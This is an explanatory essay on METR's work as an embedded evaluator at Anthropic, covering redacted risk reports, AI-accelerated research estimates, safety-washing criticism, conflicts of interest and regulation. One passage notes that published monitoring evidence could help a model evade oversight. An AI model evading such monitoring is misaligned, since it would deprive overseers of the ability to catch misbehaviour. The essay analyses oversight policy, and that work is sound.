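The assessment did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private text was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

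METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was not false, since the central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic's view that the true figure was probably lower gives it some support. But the public version omitted how close the estimate was to two and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible.

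The difference matters because Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks sets a threshold at about this point. Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR, but she was judging from partial evidence because she had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

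The episode supports both sides of the dispute over access. The public would probably not have heard about the gap if no outsider had read the private report. But Anthropic had invited the outside reader and had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's account.

In the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) called the findings significant because most details about AI and its risks had come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic did not immediately comment on the report.

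### Secrecy and public evidence

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this material to evaluators, who can then share evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR broadly agrees, and thinks developers should be able to give outsiders technical details in confidence. Without that option, developers would presumably share less.

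METR sorts confidential information into six levels (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename.

Protecting trade secrets can also serve safety, because AI could advance faster if competitors learned one company's most effective research methods. A critic of the AI race might therefore accept Anthropic's stated reason for the November redactions. But the same reason also covers information that would be merely embarrassing or bad for business to publish, and outsiders cannot tell from a redacted passage which kind was removed.

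Cotra makes the opposing case in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). She worked at METR and had just run the process that led to the Frontier Risk Report. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions if enough evidence can be published for them to judge for themselves.

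Publishing the evidence would also let people judge the evaluators' work. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated well, and a company could hire a friendly evaluator with little risk of being found out. With the evidence public, scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they have less to gain from speed than the companies' employees do.

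Cotra also wants AI companies to learn from one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them. She says they do this mainly through public reports, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for its redactions, which was to keep competitors from learning too much.

The conflict is probably more serious for some subjects than for others. Evidence that a company's research has sped up consists largely of facts about how it does research, so it is hard to publish the evidence without revealing those facts. Evidence about whether a company catches misbehaving models should usually be less useful to a competitor trying to build a stronger model, although some of it might help an attacker, or a model, evade the monitoring. The trade-secret argument is therefore stronger for the November assessment than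 for most evidence about alignment.

Cotra, who does not expect perfect transparency, cites METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face as an example of what is achievable. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. The November assessment falls well short of that standard, which was Anthropic's choice rather than METR's.

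Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if that was the only way to get the report. He thinks Congress should want to see the full report, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic, which would avoid the need for the companies' consent.

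## Does METR's involvement give AI companies unearned credibility?

A company that lets METR evaluate its models can tell the public that an outsider has examined them, whatever METR finds. Critics worry that this improves the company's reputation more than it improves safety. Safety washing means gaining a reputation for safety from activities that do little to reduce risk. It can happen without the company lying, and an honest evaluator can contribute to it unintentionally.

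Applied to METR, the argument runs as follows:

1. The public and officials take METR's involvement as a sign that it approves of the company or its model.
2. METR's evaluations cannot support such approval.
3. Companies use the resulting credibility to keep building stronger models and to put off binding rules.
4. METR should therefore refuse to work on the companies' present terms, or withdraw.

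METR largely accepts that its evaluations cannot support approval. It says it does not audit companies, and it has called pre-release testing insufficient by itself. The dispute is mainly about how people interpret METR's involvement and what companies gain from it.

### How people interpret METR's involvement

Companies' technical documents can be careful about this, as OpenAI's GPT-4 system card was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was bolder in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he proposed that every leading AI company give employee-like access to embedded evaluators such as METR. The evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", disclose incidents, and help judge whether finished models and the training behind them are aligned. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

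A reader could easily conclude that METR would be vouching for Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic was more modest in its own announcement a month later, which described evaluators sharing evidence and conclusions about risk.

In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with evaluators to make their products safer, but that there were many questions about the science and the field's independence. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that the White House favours letting the industry police itself, but that some of its officials think the existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies.

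So METR's name does not automatically reassure people in Washington, and how the wider public sees it is mostly guesswork. But the argument can still hold if METR's involvement falsely reassures enough people to reduce the pressure on companies.

### The same charge in 2023

Critics made a similar charge in 2023 against responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which METR helped to design when it was still ARC Evals. An RSP ties safeguards to measured abilities and sets out when it would be too dangerous to continue until protections improve. *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices* called RSPs one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of a major catastrophe. ARC Evals wanted them to prevent dangerous situations reliably without imposing undue burdens or stopping safe development.

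Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c (2023), argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that the responsible scaling policy (RSP) framework lacked core parts of basic risk management, gave a misleadingly rosy picture of the risks, and let companies oversell while underdelivering. He expected RSPs to do harm by default and wanted developers to build on established risk management instead. Failing that, he suggested renaming them "Voluntary Safety Commitments", which, unlike the current name, does not imply that the policies are responsible.

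Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, defended responsible scaling policies in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought good policies could reduce risk dramatically. He also thought even early ones, such as Anthropic's, created urgency about protective measures and made a pause more likely if a company could not put those measures in place fast enough. But he did not think voluntary policies were a substitute for regulation.

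Campos and Christiano therefore agreed that voluntary promises were not enough, but disagreed about whether such promises would do good or harm in the meantime. Much of the current disagreement between METR and its critics is about the same question.

### Gyges's case against METR

In a post of 16 September 2026 responding to Amodei's essay, Gyges argued that the idea of METR as a meaningful check on Anthropic was so suspicious that it looked like an attempt to evade oversight, and to sabotage oversight in general. Gyges based this on METR's social ties, size, free use of models, funding and lack of authority. Most of these facts are accurate, but some of the conclusions go further than the facts support.

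METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks this understates the problem. An accountant would normally count as conflicted after living with or dating someone at the company under audit. The accounting firm's managers, who control the accountant's career, should not have that kind of history with the company's managers either. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself by this standard, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

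METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands of employees and millions of users. Gyges doubts that more than a few of METR's staff work directly on evaluations. That is an exaggeration, since METR lists about 25 technical staff on its website and has put six people inside Anthropic. But its eleven-week assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of only two and a half people working full-time. A team that small can study a few questions in depth but cannot keep track of everything Anthropic does, which Amodei's word "verify" seems to require.

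One objection is that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, their main product. Gyges thinks METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling them, but is confident that it never would. METR confirms that it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. A security incident gives a sense of the scale. A METR researcher accidentally exposed an access key in March, and hackers used $600,000 worth of credits before anyone caught them, according to The Stack's *How a vibe-coded app let hackers use $600k worth of AI tokens*. METR said it had not noticed because its access was free.

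Free tokens for testing a company's own model are hardly a gift, because nobody can run the test without tokens, but those for METR's other research are closer to one, since METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less research. Anthropic says that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's use of free tokens is in some tension with that rule, although several companies supply them and METR could presumably manage without any one company's tokens.

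The funding link is less direct. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, and Gyges notes that its primary funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded ARC, from which METR split off. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

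METR's published list of funders includes the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. RAND and Coefficient Giving are not on the list, but METR says it has many other funders, so their absence does not contradict Gyges. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. These restrictions do not cover an investor in Anthropic who gives through a foundation. Money that reaches METR through two intermediaries probably gives the original donor little influence over a particular report. Still, if Gyges is right about the grant, people with a financial stake in Anthropic have indirectly funded its evaluator.

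METR's lack of authority may be the strongest objection, because it would remain even if METR had thousands of employees and no friends in the industry. Gyges treats it as the least important. METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice", and Gyges complains that Anthropic could have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers.

Gyges also calls METR complicit for not correcting Amodei's comparison with banking. METR's silence is weak evidence of complicity, especially since it had already said that it did not provide formal oversight. But METR has also said that it does not want to safety-wash by accident, and correcting an exaggerated account of its role would be an easy way to avoid that.

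### Job offers, friendships and politics

Evaluators have tried to write rules for their own independence. METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, asks that frontier AI companies not own or govern the evaluators embedded in them. It also asks that the evaluators have no other significant commercial business with those companies and accept no reward that depends on their findings. METR says it meets these conditions.

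The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks such rules miss most of the problem. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) examines a longer standard from the same group. The standard's checklist covers people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during an evaluation, but not those who have just left such a job or may be about to take one.

During METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention his recent employment there. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

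METR disclosed the job talks itself, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) relies on those disclosures. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest. The paper also quotes a stricter test from that policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published the full details. Many reasonable people would trust the assessment materially less if they knew about the job talks. Readers could see less than half of the most informative evidence and had to rely on METR's judgment for the rest, even if the evaluator was scrupulously fair.

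People at METR have sometimes done more than the forum's checklist requires. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, used to work at OpenAI and sold all her shares in the company to reduce any real or apparent conflict of interest.

Bak-Coleman is more worried about the whole system than about individuals. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. Even if particular people have sold their shares, he argues, the public has to be able to see the evaluators as independent, whatever their private motives.

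Axios reported that political opponents had also criticized people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face is married to Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials responded that the field has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models.

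The criticisms of METR's ties imply opposite biases. Critics who think effective altruists exaggerate the dangers of AI should expect METR to be too harsh, while those who worry about its friends at Anthropic should expect it to be too lenient. These biases need not cancel out, because an evaluator could be alarmist about AI in general and still be generous to the company its friends work for.

### The comparison with bank examiners

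Amodei's comparison describes where evaluators sit reasonably well. It works much less well for the powers that make a bank examiner hard to ignore:

| | US federal bank examiners | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can inspect the bank's records by law; their agencies can impose orders and fines | None, beyond a contractual right to publish |
| Pay | A salary from the agency, which may draw on compulsory fees from banks | A salary from METR, which lives mainly on donations; free tokens from Anthropic |
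| Staffing | Agencies with thousands of employees | Six people from an organisation of about 35 |
| Right to stay | The bank cannot expel them | Anthropic can end their access |
| Publication | Findings about a particular bank are normally confidential | METR publishes, subject to some redactions |

An evaluator's independence depends more on whether the company can end the arrangement than on whether the company pays. Some bank supervisors are funded by the banks they supervise, but a bank cannot stop paying because it dislikes a finding. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but Anthropic can end the arrangement.

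Federal law also bars examiners from working on a matter that affects a company they are negotiating a job with, so an examiner in the position of METR's job-seeking evaluator would have had to withdraw.

METR does better than bank examiners on publication, because anyone can read its criticisms of Anthropic, while a bank's customers cannot normally read what examiners thought of the bank.

Gyges calls the comparison a "malicious lie", which goes beyond the evidence. Amodei wrote that embedding evaluators had a precedent in banking, and he called on governments to require other companies to do the same. He did not write that METR had a regulator's powers. But a reader who knows only that bank supervisors are powerful would think METR is more powerful than it is.

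### The May 2026 review

METR's best reply to the charge that it gives AI companies unearned credibility is that it has publicly criticised them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

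Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey, METR found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research, but AI could also increase the danger by substantially speeding up research that people still partly did. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no". It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and other evidence that might give earlier warning of progress.

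METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It came to agree that the risk was very low because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model was automating a key field.

Anthropic planned changes to the public report in response, and METR updated its review in anticipation of them. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the conclusion inadequately supported. METR published both versions, so Anthropic could not remove the criticism by revising its report. METR recommended that people read the original review, which assessed the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

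In May, October and November, METR did not simply approve Anthropic's evidence. It criticized the evidence but agreed that the risk was low. A busy reader, investor or official may remember only the agreement. METR can hardly avoid this if it believes the risk is low, so some safety washing could happen even with a blunt and honest evaluator.

### Effects on releases

It is hard to point to a model that a company delayed or withheld because of something METR found. METR's visible effects have mostly been on documents and methods. For example, after METR asked for details, Anthropic corrected its account of how it had trained Claude Opus 4. METR also made recommendations about OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In October 2025, METR published a summary with OpenAI's follow-up.

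Timing explains some of this. The May review covered a model that was already on sale. METR published its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 weeks after making them. A company might also hold back a model after a private warning and never tell anyone, or take more care because it knows METR will look. But a critic has no reason to assume these effects exist, and METR has not shown that they are large.

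METR regards its voluntary work as a prototype for the formal arrangements it called for in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. If this is the purpose, whether laws come to require such arrangements is a better measure of METR's success than its effect on model releases.

### Voluntary work and binding rules

Critics fear that a working voluntary scheme gives officials a reason to delay regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, when Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The fear gets some support from a White House official, who told Axios that if the companies thought the situation was so dire, they had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". But the official's argument for leaving matters to the companies did not depend on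 METR, and Washington might have been just as slow without it.

There is better evidence that voluntary work has informed proposals for law. METR gives the European AI Office technical help under a contract on assessing loss-of-control risks. Amodei has also moved from a voluntary commitment towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of AI development, and describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start on following that framework. However, this is only a proposal, and a company that helps to write the rules may get rules that suit it.

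Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits. Voluntary evaluations evidently did not prevent that requirement, though nobody can know whether it would have come sooner or been stricter without them. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Axios that what companies were doing was good but depended only on their goodwill. A legal duty would remove that dependence, because a company could not end the audits after a bad report.

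Even if the law required audits, auditors would need a standard to check against, and Cotra doubts that the science can supply one for loss of control. There are also few people who know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked at the AI companies, hope to work there, or have friends who do. Strict conflict-of-interest rules might exclude much of the existing talent, but Gyges's objections would still apply under loose ones.

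If METR withdrew, the companies could use other evaluators. Anthropic already works with the consultancy Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio, and Axios reports that many businesses, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, evaluate AI systems for clients. Some replacements might depend more on the companies' money than METR does. The public would also stop getting METR's findings, such as the gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates of how fast its research was speeding up.

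Refusing particular terms is more promising than leaving altogether. Amodei named METR as his example of an embedded evaluator, so a public refusal would embarrass Anthropic. METR has this leverage only if it is willing to leave, and could use it to ask for a fixed term that Anthropic cannot end early, or for a promise to let METR correct public descriptions of its role.
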